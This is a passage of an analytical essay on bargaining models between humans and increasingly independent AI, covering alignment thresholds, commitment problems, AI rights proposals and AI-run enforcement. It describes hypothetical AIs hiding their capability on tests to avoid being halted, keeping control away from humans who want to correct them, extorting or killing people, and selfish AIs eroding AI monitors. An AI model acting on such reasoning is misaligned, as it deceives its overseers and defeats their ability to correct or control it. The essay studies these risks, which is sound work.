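| 0.9 | 10% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sometimes people need a larger share to stay productive than to be satisfied. Suppose they need 30 percent of resources to keep power stations and chip factories running. The AI then gains from exchange only if its independence, the fraction of its potential output it can produce without people, is below 0.7. At 0.75, human help would add a quarter of the AI's potential output but take 30 percent of resources, so the AI would choose to work without it.

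Even when a beneficial agreement exists, the parties may reach a different one. Suppose θ is 0.5 and a breakdown would cost humans half their baseline. With equal bargaining weights, humans get 24 percent of resources and end up better off than they started. With a weight of 0.9 on the AI, they get 11.5 percent and a payoff of 0.44. As the AI's weight approaches 1, humans get only the larger of what they would have had after a breakdown and what it takes to keep them working. This can be less than their baseline even if the AI can produce nothing without them.

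Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters and found that an agreement of the right kind existed in 62 percent of them. Exchange alone kept humans above their baseline in only 37 percent, and the AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities. He also traced one path along which capability, independence, bargaining power and the cost of conflict all rise. There, exchange stopped protecting humans when the AI's independence reached about 0.34, although agreements that would have protected them existed until it reached 0.67.

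Humans' one other source of leverage is the damage they could do to the AI if talks failed. Suppose they could destroy 3 units of its output. A fully independent AI with a capability of 10 would give up as much as 30 percent of resources to avoid this, which is more than enough. With a capability of 100 it would give up at most 3 percent, and with a capability of 1,000 at most 0.3 percent. Damage that doesn't grow with the AI's capability soon stops mattering. Even while the threat works, humans depend on it for their share, and the AI would be better off if they didn't exist.

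Competition among AI systems helps humans but may not get them enough. If several AI systems bid for human help and only one can have it, they raise their offers until the winner gains nothing from the deal, and humans get the whole value of their contribution. But if the AI's independence is 0.9, that value is 10 percent of resources, and humans need 20 percent. The systems may also bargain as a single party because they are copies of one model or belong to one company.

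### Whether AI will go on needing people

Mohseni assumes that an AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, but nothing in the model implies this. He names two developments that would end the AI's dependence: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. He also allows that the dependence might not end if the economy keeps creating new tasks for people.

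His historical evidence consists of analogies. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, after it acquired another way to do one of their essential jobs. Very unequal partnerships do sometimes last. Most complex cells still need their mitochondria, and people keep domestic animals whose breeding they control. But humans in the position of domestic animals would live on the AI's terms. These cases show that a partner can become dispensable, but not how likely people are to become so.

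The best-known argument that people will stay useful rests on comparative advantage. Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. He imagines a doctor whose hour of work is worth $200. The computing power that could replace her would produce $1,000 of value in that hour as a doctor, but $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it for engineering while she sees the patients therefore produces more value overall. Smith argues that more computing power doesn't remove this effect, because a richer society finds more valuable uses for it, so using it on lesser tasks stays expensive. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* makes the same case on the grounds that people are limited by time and AI by computing power.

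Comparative advantage determines which work people would do, but not how well they would live from it. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that it does not settle wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. People could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks and earn a fraction of their present pay.

In the bargaining model, comparative advantage means only that the AI's independence is below 1, but humans need it to be below 1 by more than the share they require. Suppose the land and energy that support Smith's doctor for an hour could instead run AI that produces $300. She still adds $200 by seeing patients, but an AI that doesn't care about her would gain $100 by taking those resources. The standard theory of trade leaves out this possibility because it assumes that both countries, or both workers, survive and keep what they have.

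Smith himself makes this exception. His argument depends on a limit on computing that isn't also a limit on people. If energy can be turned into more computing, he writes, it could make economic sense to starve people to produce more AI. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but the land and human effort they used became worth more in other uses. When Smith reposted the essay two years later, he stressed that he had called plentiful jobs possible rather than certain, and he favoured some legal limit on the energy and land that data centres may use.

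Smith doubts that the exception will matter soon. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that computing is limited by something other than energy. He also expects governments to step in before people go hungry. His account is plausible for an economy in which people own the AI and collect its profits, as he assumes. He lists the end of that arrangement among the things worth worrying about.

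### How much the AI would have to care

If exchange fails, humans stay above their baseline only if the AI gives weight to their payoff. Suppose the AI is fully independent, humans cannot harm it, and they again need 20 percent. Leaving them that share reduces the AI's own output by 0.2κ and gives them 0.632. The AI gains from this only if α × 0.632 exceeds (1 − α) × 0.2κ, so α must be greater than 0.2κ/(0.2κ + 0.632). A larger share wouldn't lower this requirement, because each further increase benefits humans less.

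An AI with overwhelming bargaining power has to care more than this, because it can choose exactly how much to leave humans and so weighs each bit of resources separately. At a human share of 20 percent, leaving slightly more raises the human payoff at a rate of 1.84 and lowers the AI's output at a rate of κ. Unless α is large enough for the gain to offset the loss, the AI leaves humans less than 20 percent.

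| AI's capability, κ | Lower bound on α under any dividing rule | α required when the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

These numbers depend on the units in which we measure the two payoffs, which are as arbitrary here as they were in the valley, so 0.97 doesn't mean that 97 percent of the AI's motives must be benevolent. If we measured the output of the AI with a capability of 100 in units ten times as large, its capability would be 10, and the same AI, making the same choices, would need an alignment of 0.76. With any fixed choice of units, the required alignment still tends towards 1 as capability grows.

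Even the trend depends on an assumption that Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from one more unit of resources must grow without limit relative to the value humans at their baseline get from the same unit. This assumption fails if human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability. With a capability of 1,000 and resources 500 times as productive for humans as before AI, humans need only 0.2 percent of the resources. The lower bound is then 0.76, the same as with a capability of 10 and resources 5 times as productive. Mohseni replies that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can shrink those needs only so far.

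In his simulations, the alignment required depended heavily on whether the AI's goals scaled with its capability. When they did, 42 percent of the parameter combinations required an alignment of at least 0.9, compared with none when they didn't. For an AI that was highly independent, strong in bargaining and dangerous to fight, the median requirement was 0.98 with goals that scaled and 0.51 with goals that didn't, so even an AI with limited goals would have to care about people quite a lot.

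By contrast, the choice of dividing rule hardly matters once the AI has little need for people. In a smaller set of runs with independence above 0.8, the median requirement was 0.973 under Nash's rule, 0.963 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and 0.965 under the egalitarian rule. The results are close because all three rules divide the gain from human help, which is very small when the AI is this independent.

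Training may also produce an AI that cares about a proxy for human welfare, such as what people report in surveys, instead of welfare itself. Suppose half of that proxy follows human welfare and the other half is constant. An AI that gives the proxy a weight of 0.98 would then bargain like one that gives human welfare a weight of 0.96, which is just below the weight required at a capability of 100.

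### Why an AI might leave people alone

Many people doubt that an AI with vast resources would deny humans the little they need. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If that were all humans needed, an AI with a capability of 1,000 would need to weight their payoff at only about one in a million. Training on human writing could easily leave an AI with that much concern for people, even if developers failed at everything more ambitious they tried.

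This is a strong argument that an AI that cared even slightly about humans could leave them well off, but it gives no reason to expect generosity from an AI that didn't care at all. A billionaire would never miss $100, but most strangers who ask him for it won't get it. If the AI has a goal that more resources would always advance, anything it leaves to humans is still a loss. And until it can collect sunlight in space, the resources within its reach are the ones people live on, so humans would need a much larger share of them when the AI first stops needing humans.

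In *Consider granting AIs freedom* and the discussion that followed, Barnett (2024) argues that as AI systems come to dominate the economy, people will matter less and become safer, because harming them will be less useful even though it will be easier. He compares humans to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never stand in the way of anyone's plans. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with them would have a reason to oppose them, but they don't, so there is little reason to.

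Barnett considers the objection that humans might be more like wild animals, which people kill unintentionally when they clear a forest. He expects humans to fare better because they can negotiate and make agreements. He adds that humans might enhance their own abilities enough to keep up with AI, and that AI systems might adopt a norm against harming less capable agents because each generation of AI will be vulnerable to the next.

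Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered that such bargains can amount to extortion. He imagines an AI that would double its expected wealth if its slow human business partners fell sick and died. Releasing a pandemic might be worth it to the AI even with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. Both sides could do better if the people paid the AI not to release one. But another AI could then demand a higher payment five minutes later. The terms get worse as humans have less to offer and less ability to resist, until humans are offered a painless death in return for not fighting back, which is still a Pareto improvement over a war that they would lose.

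Barnett accepted that extortion might happen, but he doubted that it would leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much new wealth. He expected people to get at least a comfortable retirement, though he acknowledged that he hadn't fully defended this view. He was right to use the world before AI as the baseline, but growth in total wealth doesn't determine how much of it humans receive. In the valley, S and W can end up farming every field while W's share drops from 9 percent to 3 percent.

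Mohseni concedes part of Barnett's case. If the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, people keep their baseline even when no agreement is reached. An S that farms 91 percent and ignores the rest is no danger to W. The two no longer gain from dealing with each other, but neither is harmed. The disagreement is therefore about whether the AI will want what people have. Hunter-gatherers are a doubtful precedent because people who wanted their land took much of it, whether or not the hunter-gatherers were a political obstacle to anyone.

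### Giving an AI what it cheaply wants

If the danger comes from insatiable goals, one response is to look for goals that can be satisfied. Some AI safety researchers propose that developers satisfy an AI's unintended preferences whenever doing so takes few resources, as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. For example, if an AI wants a high score on each task, developers could guarantee one. Hunger is similar. It isn't a moral motive and can drive people to steal, but feeding them removes that reason to steal.

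Developers could measure such a preference with lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. Suppose taking control is worth 1 to the AI, getting caught is worth 0, and the AI would give up a guaranteed high score only for a gamble with more than a 99 percent chance of taking control. The score is then worth 0.99 to it. If it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that developers will keep their promise, cooperating is worth about 0.89, and it would try to take over only if it thought its chance of success was above 89 percent. An AI that wants to turn as much matter as possible into something else might value the same score at 0.001, and would try even with a one in a thousand chance of success.

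This approach suits the period when people are still the stronger party. An AI vastly more powerful than humanity might well put its chances of success above 89 percent. Many AI systems may also have mixed motives. If most of an AI's preferences are easy to satisfy but some are ambitious, the ambitious ones could determine what it does once the others are met, although it would still have its high scores to lose. The two can be hard to tell apart, since wanting a high score today resembles wanting permanent control over one's scores. The AI may also hide what it wants, or doubt that developers will give it what they promised.

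Commercial pressure also works against modest goals. Companies have a reason to train systems that keep going after they have enough, because those systems are more useful on hard problems than ones that stop. Even a system whose goals really were modest might build another that keeps going, to make sure those goals are met.

Good evidence supports only part of the insatiable-goals premise. Experiments have found AI systems acting on goals that their developers didn't intend, so the two sides' goals can differ. There is also a fairly persuasive theoretical argument that more resources would help with almost any open-ended goal. But nobody has shown that far more capable systems will have open-ended goals, or that resources will become more valuable to them without limit. Mohseni presents this last claim as an assumption.

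### People who want to be able to correct the AI

Satisfying humans takes few resources if all they want is to consume. Many also want to be able to correct an AI that is doing something wrong. Allowing this requires a different kind of sacrifice from the AI, because if people can change its goal, it may not achieve the goal it has now.

Mohseni adds this to the model by giving human control a weight c in the human payoff and consumption the rest. For each unit of control, people correct the AI with probability ρ. He assumes that no gain in consumption can make up for losing all control, so control is a non-tradable preference, like W's refusal to sell its graves. He also caps the value of the AI's goal at 1, so the model doesn't rely on the premise of insatiable goals.

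Granting a unit of control lowers the AI's payoff by (1 − α)ρg, where g is the value of its goal at the agreed share of resources, and raises it by αc because the AI cares about people. An AI with all the bargaining power will therefore keep control for itself unless α is at least ρg/(ρg + c). This threshold rises as people get better at overseeing the AI, so the AI has to care more about them to accept oversight. Suppose control makes up half of the human payoff and the AI would otherwise achieve its goal completely. Then α must be at least 0.17 if people would correct the AI 10 percent of the time, and at least 0.64 if they would correct it 90 percent of the time.

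These thresholds don't rise with capability, so they never approach perfect alignment, but they also don't fall as humans become cheaper to feed and house. The comfortable retirement Barnett describes would therefore satisfy someone who wants only comfort, but would leave someone who also wants a say worse off than before AI.

### Who gets paid for a scarce input

The model so far treats humanity as a single party that offers or withholds its help. In practice, an AI that needs electricity or repairs can often buy them from more than one group of people. Suppose two identical groups could each supply what it needs. If one asks for more than its disagreement payoff, the other can ask for slightly less and win the contract. No matter how badly the AI needs the input, the groups undercut each other until the winner gets only its disagreement payoff, which is below its baseline if conflict would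 harm it.

Leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. This is why many proposals for governing AI rely on controlling advanced chips and data centres. Mohseni works through a case in which 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on. That group stays above its baseline even with no alignment until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92. To stay above theirs, the other 95 percent need an alignment of 0.81 when independence is 0.5 and 0.96 when it is 0.9.

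The gap comes from two assumptions about the larger group. It has less bargaining power because the AI can replace any of its members with another, and it would lose 80 percent of its baseline in a conflict, while the small group would lose 20 percent. If the larger group had the small group's bargaining power and conflict losses, it would also need no alignment when independence is 0.5. The assumptions are reasonable, but nobody has measured the quantities they describe.

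Like the weak neighbours who could each help S irrigate, suppliers can protect themselves only by refusing together. Otherwise, most people would depend on how the few with leverage chose to treat them. Mohseni compares this with the finding that states that need little tax from their citizens tend to be less accountable to them. A government that controlled the chips and got its income from AI companies would be in a similar position.

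## Making the agreement hold when power shifts

Suppose W and S agree that W will get 22.9 percent of the valley every year. W's payoff rises from 3, before S arrived, to 4.8, because S can farm only 60 percent of the land without W's help. But S is building pumps that will let it farm 90 percent alone. Once the pumps run, Nash's rule gives W 9.5 percent of the valley and a payoff of 3.1. S can promise to keep the old terms, but it would later gain 13 percent of the valley by reopening the talks, and W would have very little help left to withhold. If W foresees this, it may wreck the pumps while it still can.

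If the pumps only replace W's help, the two sides are fighting over a fixed amount of land, and W can wreck the pumps to keep what S would have gained. If the pumps also raise S's harvests by half, S's payoff becomes 150(1 − x).

| What happens | W's share | W's payoff | S's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| W wrecks the pumps and the old terms continue | 22.9% | 4.8 | 77.1 |
| S finishes the pumps and bargains again | 9.5% | 3.1 | 135.8 |
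| S finishes the pumps and gives W 30 percent | 30% | 5.5 | 105 |

Both sides would do better with the pumps and 30 percent for W than with no pumps. But once the pumps were running, S would gain by offering W only 9.5 percent. W therefore expects 3.1 if it lets S go on and 4.8 if it wrecks the pumps, so it wrecks them.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it is one of their main explanations for war. War is puzzling because it destroys things both sides want. In an example from Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a war between two equally strong sides would destroy a fifth of all resources. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons rational states might still fight. They may have private information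 about their strength and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a settlement. Trust is difficult when one state's power is growing, because that state will be able to demand better terms later. Salib and Goldstein mention the First World War and the Peloponnesian War as conflicts that arguably began this way.

S could try to compensate W in advance. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why this fails when a shift in power is large and fast. Suppose the pumps will start next year and harvests can't be stored. Even if S gave W the whole valley this year, W's payoff would rise only from 4.8 to 10, enough to offset about three years of getting 3.1 instead of 4.8. If W looks further ahead than that, nothing S can give this year is enough. If the pumps took ten years to build, S would have more time to compensate W, and W's losses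 would arrive more slowly.

### When people would stop AI from becoming independent

To study the same problem, Mohseni adds a second period to his model of humans and AI. In the first period, the AI still depends on people, and the two sides agree on a division. People can then keep that division in place by halting the development of more capable and independent AI. If they don't, the two sides bargain again after the AI has become stronger.

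People halt whenever the later agreement would give them less than they already have. If they would halt at given levels of AI independence, bargaining power and cost of conflict, they would also halt at any higher levels that still allowed an agreement. If the AI could commit in the first period to a later share, people would halt only when no later share could benefit both sides.

In Mohseni's example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100 and resources become about three times as productive for people. He varied how independent the AI became and how much bargaining power it gained, then counted the cases in which people halted even though both sides could have gained by continuing.

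| AI's alignment in both periods | Cases with a wasteful halt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | None |

An AI that cares a good deal about people can therefore make a wasteful halt more likely than one that doesn't care at all. With an alignment of 0.8, the AI gives people all the resources in the first period, so they have a lot to lose. Later they would need only 30 percent to be equally well off, and the AI could use the other 70 percent with fifty times its old capability. But an AI with overwhelming bargaining power would leave them that 30 percent only if its alignment were at least 0.995. If its alignment were lower, people would do better to stop.

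Like Mohseni's earlier figures, these percentages aren't probabilities. He also treats humanity as a single party that can stop. If one country stopped and another carried on, the country that stopped would have given up the gains without preventing the shift.

### Why a capable AI would hide its ability

People can halt a dangerous transition only if they notice it. Suppose they test how capable each AI is, and half of the highly capable ones are misaligned, but nobody can tell which. Letting an AI continue is worth 1 to people if it is weak, 10 if it is capable and aligned, and −20 if it is capable and misaligned. Halting is worth 0. People expect −5 from letting a capable AI continue, so they halt every AI that they find to be highly capable.

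Suppose that continuing is worth 10 to an AI, that underperforming on the test lowers its payoff by 1, and that the test catches 30 percent of AIs that underperform deliberately. A capable AI that performs honestly gets 0, because people halt it. One that hides its ability expects 0.7 × 10 − 1, or 6. These payoffs give a misaligned AI a reason to hide its ability, and an aligned one has at least as much reason, since it also values the good it expects to do by continuing. Mohseni proves that under conditions like these every capable AI hides its ability, so catching one hiding is no evidence that it is misaligned.

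If one AI in ten is highly capable, people still let an AI continue after a poor result, because most AIs with poor results really are weak. But their expected value is only 0.55 per AI, compared with 0.9 if AIs took the tests honestly. In this example, once more than about 22 percent of AIs are highly capable, people no longer trust a poor result enough to let the AI continue.

Better detection helps, but even a misaligned AI would keep hiding its ability until the test caught 90 percent of the AIs that did so. Mohseni recommends that people not base the decision to halt on capability alone. If they could verify an AI's alignment and let capable aligned AIs continue, an aligned AI would gain from being open about what it can do. Without a way to verify alignment, they are asking it to report a fact that will get it shut down. Researchers have got language models to underperform deliberately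 on capability tests, which shows that the behaviour is possible but not that models will choose it to avoid being halted.

Hidden ability also makes fighting more likely. Two sides that disagree about who would win may find no division that both prefer to a fight, as with the ecologists and animal welfarists. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2026) that failures of information and of commitment are both unusually likely between humans and AI. People struggle to measure what an AI can do or to interpret its internal workings, and its abilities may grow suddenly, leaving little time to adjust an agreement.

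### Giving AIs the right to trade

Salib (a legal scholar) and Goldstein propose to reduce this danger by giving AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. They begin with a game in which each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower it permanently.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
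| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. The threat of punishment doesn't deter an AI that expects people to delete it, because it has nothing more to fear from a court.

A right not to be deleted might help a little. Salib and Goldstein suppose that if people put an AI to work for them but respect this right, the AI gets 1,500 by obeying and people get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to a war that would give it 1,000, and people prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, which would give them 3,000. But the result is fragile, because if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is no longer enough to give the AI 1,000 and people 3,000.

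Trade increases the total value available to the two sides. Suppose people trade computing power for the AI's vaccine designs, and each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. A contract not to attack wouldn't be enough, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce the small exchanges, and the prospect of many more gives each side a reason not to attack. Attacking still makes sense if the other side is about to attack, so peace also requires each side to expect the other to keep it.

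The arithmetic depends on how much the two sides value the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth 1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300. The total exceeds 5,000 only if that drop is less than 0.06 percent.

Their model also sets an attacker's total at 5,000, however much it gained from earlier trade. If an attacker could keep those gains, it would lose only the exchanges still to come, and attacking would be the better choice once fewer than 1,667 remained. An AI that expects to become self-sufficient knows that the exchanges will end. People know this too, so they have a reason to attack before then. The commitment problem therefore returns unless both sides expect to need each other for a long time.

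Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they concern groups of people who were not about to stop needing each other.

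Salib and Goldstein make an exception for AIs so powerful that they need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Giving such an AI rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." They expect a long period before such AIs exist, when AIs are dangerous but can still gain from people.

They also worry that an AI could use its earnings to move beyond that period, so they would attach duties to its rights. It could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve itself without human oversight, and it would have to report how it used computing power. Penalties would depend on how much closer a violation had brought the AI to being ungovernable, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. People could also prepare to damage what an AI values, for example with an emergency system that crippled the production of advanced chips, which might harm an AI far more than it harmed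 people. An off-switch that worked only some of the time would help for the same reason.

These duties could slow the shift in power while people can still inspect AIs and punish them. Once an AI can evade inspection and survive punishment, the rules work only if it chooses to follow them.

### Whether an AI could trust people's promises

People must also be able to commit to their promises to an AI. While people are stronger, an AI has to rely on courts that people run. A promise not to delete or retrain it is hard to believe, because people could save themselves trouble by breaking it. If they expect the AI to become stronger, they also have the same motive W had for wrecking the pumps.

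Salib and Goldstein think that trading rights are more credible because people profit from respecting them. Foreign companies can't vote, for instance, but governments rarely tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, since the companies would then stop doing business there. They also recommend granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak. People could simply command a weak AI, so paying it instead would be a costly sign that they meant to cooperate.

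This is a reasonable way to build trust, but their answer to another worry weakens it. Some people fear that rights, once granted, would be impossible to withdraw. Salib and Goldstein reply that after a serious attack by some AIs, people would probably unite against sharing the world with AIs, and the rights would not stop them. That may reassure people, but an AI that had done nothing wrong would have to allow for the chance of losing its property because of what another AI did.

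An AI strong enough to punish people for breaking their promises could rely on those promises more easily, but people would then need a guarantee that the AI would keep its own.

### What a stronger AI would take

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful about AIs that no court can control. He imagines a superintelligent AI that cares only about making paperclips and needs zinc, which it can buy or steal from people. He then removes people's protections one at a time.

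| People's remaining protection | What the AI does | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Buys the zinc | Punishing costs people less than the theft would |
| They can move to a rival AI | Takes only some of the zinc | The AI is patient |
| They will produce less if it takes too much | Taxes them | The AI is patient |
| They can refuse to produce until paid | Pays in advance | The AI is patient; otherwise it ignores them |

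To see how patience helps, suppose the AI could take all the zinc and get 10 this year, but people would then produce so little that it got only 2 in each later year. If it took less, it could get 6 every year. It does better by holding back if it values each year's zinc more than half as much as the previous year's. Thompson expects a digital AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

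In the last row, the AI deals with people only once, so the prospect of future taxes can't restrain it. People produce just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay first, so people don't have to trust it. The AI can trust people to deliver because it is strong enough to seize what little they have if they don't.

All of this depends on the AI wanting what people produce. Suppose it builds machines that can work the seized mines and yield 7 a year. Stealing now gives it 10 this year and 7 in every later year, while taxing people gives it 6 a year. Stealing gives it more every year, so it steals no matter how patient it is. Patience can even hurt people, because a patient AI may trade honestly while it needs them, wait until its machines are ready, and then take everything.

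Thompson briefly considers an AI that has no use for people's output. It might have little reason to steal, but could still harm people as a by-product, as a factory does when it pollutes a river. He suggests that people could pay it to do less harm, if the terms were easy enough to define and enforce. But it is hard to see who would enforce them, and if people had something the AI wanted enough to accept as payment, it might take it without agreeing to anything in return.

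He also asks whether people can avoid the worst outcomes, which is a lower standard than fairness. He allows that an AI might enslave people, and argues that a patient owner would give them food, education and medical care if this raised their output. That would be better than extinction, but it could leave them far worse off than they were before AI.

### When the enforcers are AIs

If people can no longer enforce an agreement, perhaps other AIs will. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people should care most about having a law that all parties accept, under which they could live on income from their property. AIs that rely on property law to deal with one another might hesitate to make an exception for human property. Mohseni replies that this moves the problem to the enforcer, because people would depend on how much the AI enforcing the law cares about them. If the restraint is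 instead built into each AI, it is a form of alignment.

Enforcement by AIs also has to survive competition among the AIs. Suppose some AIs leave 20 percent of their resources to people while others leave nothing, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. The selfish AIs will gain share unless monitors take at least 20 percent of their resources on average. If monitors confiscate half the resources of each selfish AI they catch, they must catch at least 40 percent of the selfish AIs.

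If the monitors are drawn from the AI population, selfish AIs can weaken enforcement as they spread, which helps them spread further. Suppose monitors would catch 80 percent of selfish AIs if nearly all AIs were well behaved, and that this rate falls as selfish AIs replace honest monitors. The penalties are then strong enough to make selfish AIs die out while they make up less than half of the population, but above half they take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch, which is harder if only another AI is capable enough to monitor it.

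### Whether an AI would keep its word without an enforcer

Some people have hoped that a very capable AI would honour a bargain because of the way it makes decisions. They draw on a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to town only if he will pay her once they arrive. She can tell from his face whether he will. If he would see no point in paying once he was safe, she leaves him to die. Some newer decision theories recommend paying, because the driver's prediction depends on the same reasoning that determines whether the man pays. By analogy, an AI might reward people for having built and released it.

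An AI safety researcher argued in 2022 that this analogy fails because people, unlike the driver, can't tell before releasing an AI whether it will repay them or only appears likely to. Suppose release is worth 100 to an AI and repaying people would reduce that by 10. If people could see what each AI would do and released only faithful ones, a faithful AI would get 90 and a treacherous one 0. If they release both, the faithful one still gets 90 but the treacherous one gets 100. An AI that reasons well about such predictions will notice that its faithfulness had no effect on its release.

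The argument is sound but incomplete, because people wouldn't need to read an AI perfectly. In this example, repaying them becomes worthwhile for an AI if they release every faithful AI and stop more than one treacherous AI in ten. If repayment meant giving up 50, they would have to stop more than half. They would also have to be willing to hold back an AI they distrusted. If they would release it anyway, as companies in a race might, it has nothing to repay. This arrangement is a one-sided version of the programs described earlier that can read each other's code, and it fails if people can't read the AI well enough.

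One reply is that a sufficiently thoughtful AI might choose its policy as if it did not yet know whether it would be the AI or one of the people. It would then have a reason to treat people well, much as Rawls's parties do when they don't know their place in society. Its proponents admit that this idea is speculative. It is also unclear how much knowledge the AI should set aside, and an AI might become very powerful without reasoning this way.

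Another reply assumes that the universe has many branches. In branches where people built an AI that shared their values, they could spend some of their resources on what misaligned AIs want, in return for those AIs sparing people in other branches. This could appeal to anyone who, like W, gains less from each further share. One commenter would gladly take a guaranteed good future for 100 million people, including loved ones, over a 1 percent chance of anything larger. Critics answer that misaligned AIs could have countless different goals, so the people who succeeded would struggle to know which AIs to compensate and for what. They think such a trade might at best get people something like an asteroid.

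Other AI safety researchers accept most of the point about decision theory but think an AI might still make small concessions to people, perhaps out of slight concern for them. One thinks a misaligned AI is somewhat likely to spend at least a tiny fraction of its resources, between a millionth and a trillionth, on what living people want. A millionth of the Sun's output is about two thousand times the sunlight that reaches Earth, while a trillionth is about a five-hundredth of that sunlight. If the AI controlled many stars, even a trillionth of their output could be plenty.

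He doesn't conclude that people would be safe. An AI willing to make such a concession might still kill hundreds of millions of people in a fight for control, or because it was racing rival AIs and had no time to be careful. It might then offer the survivors a choice between being frozen and being killed.
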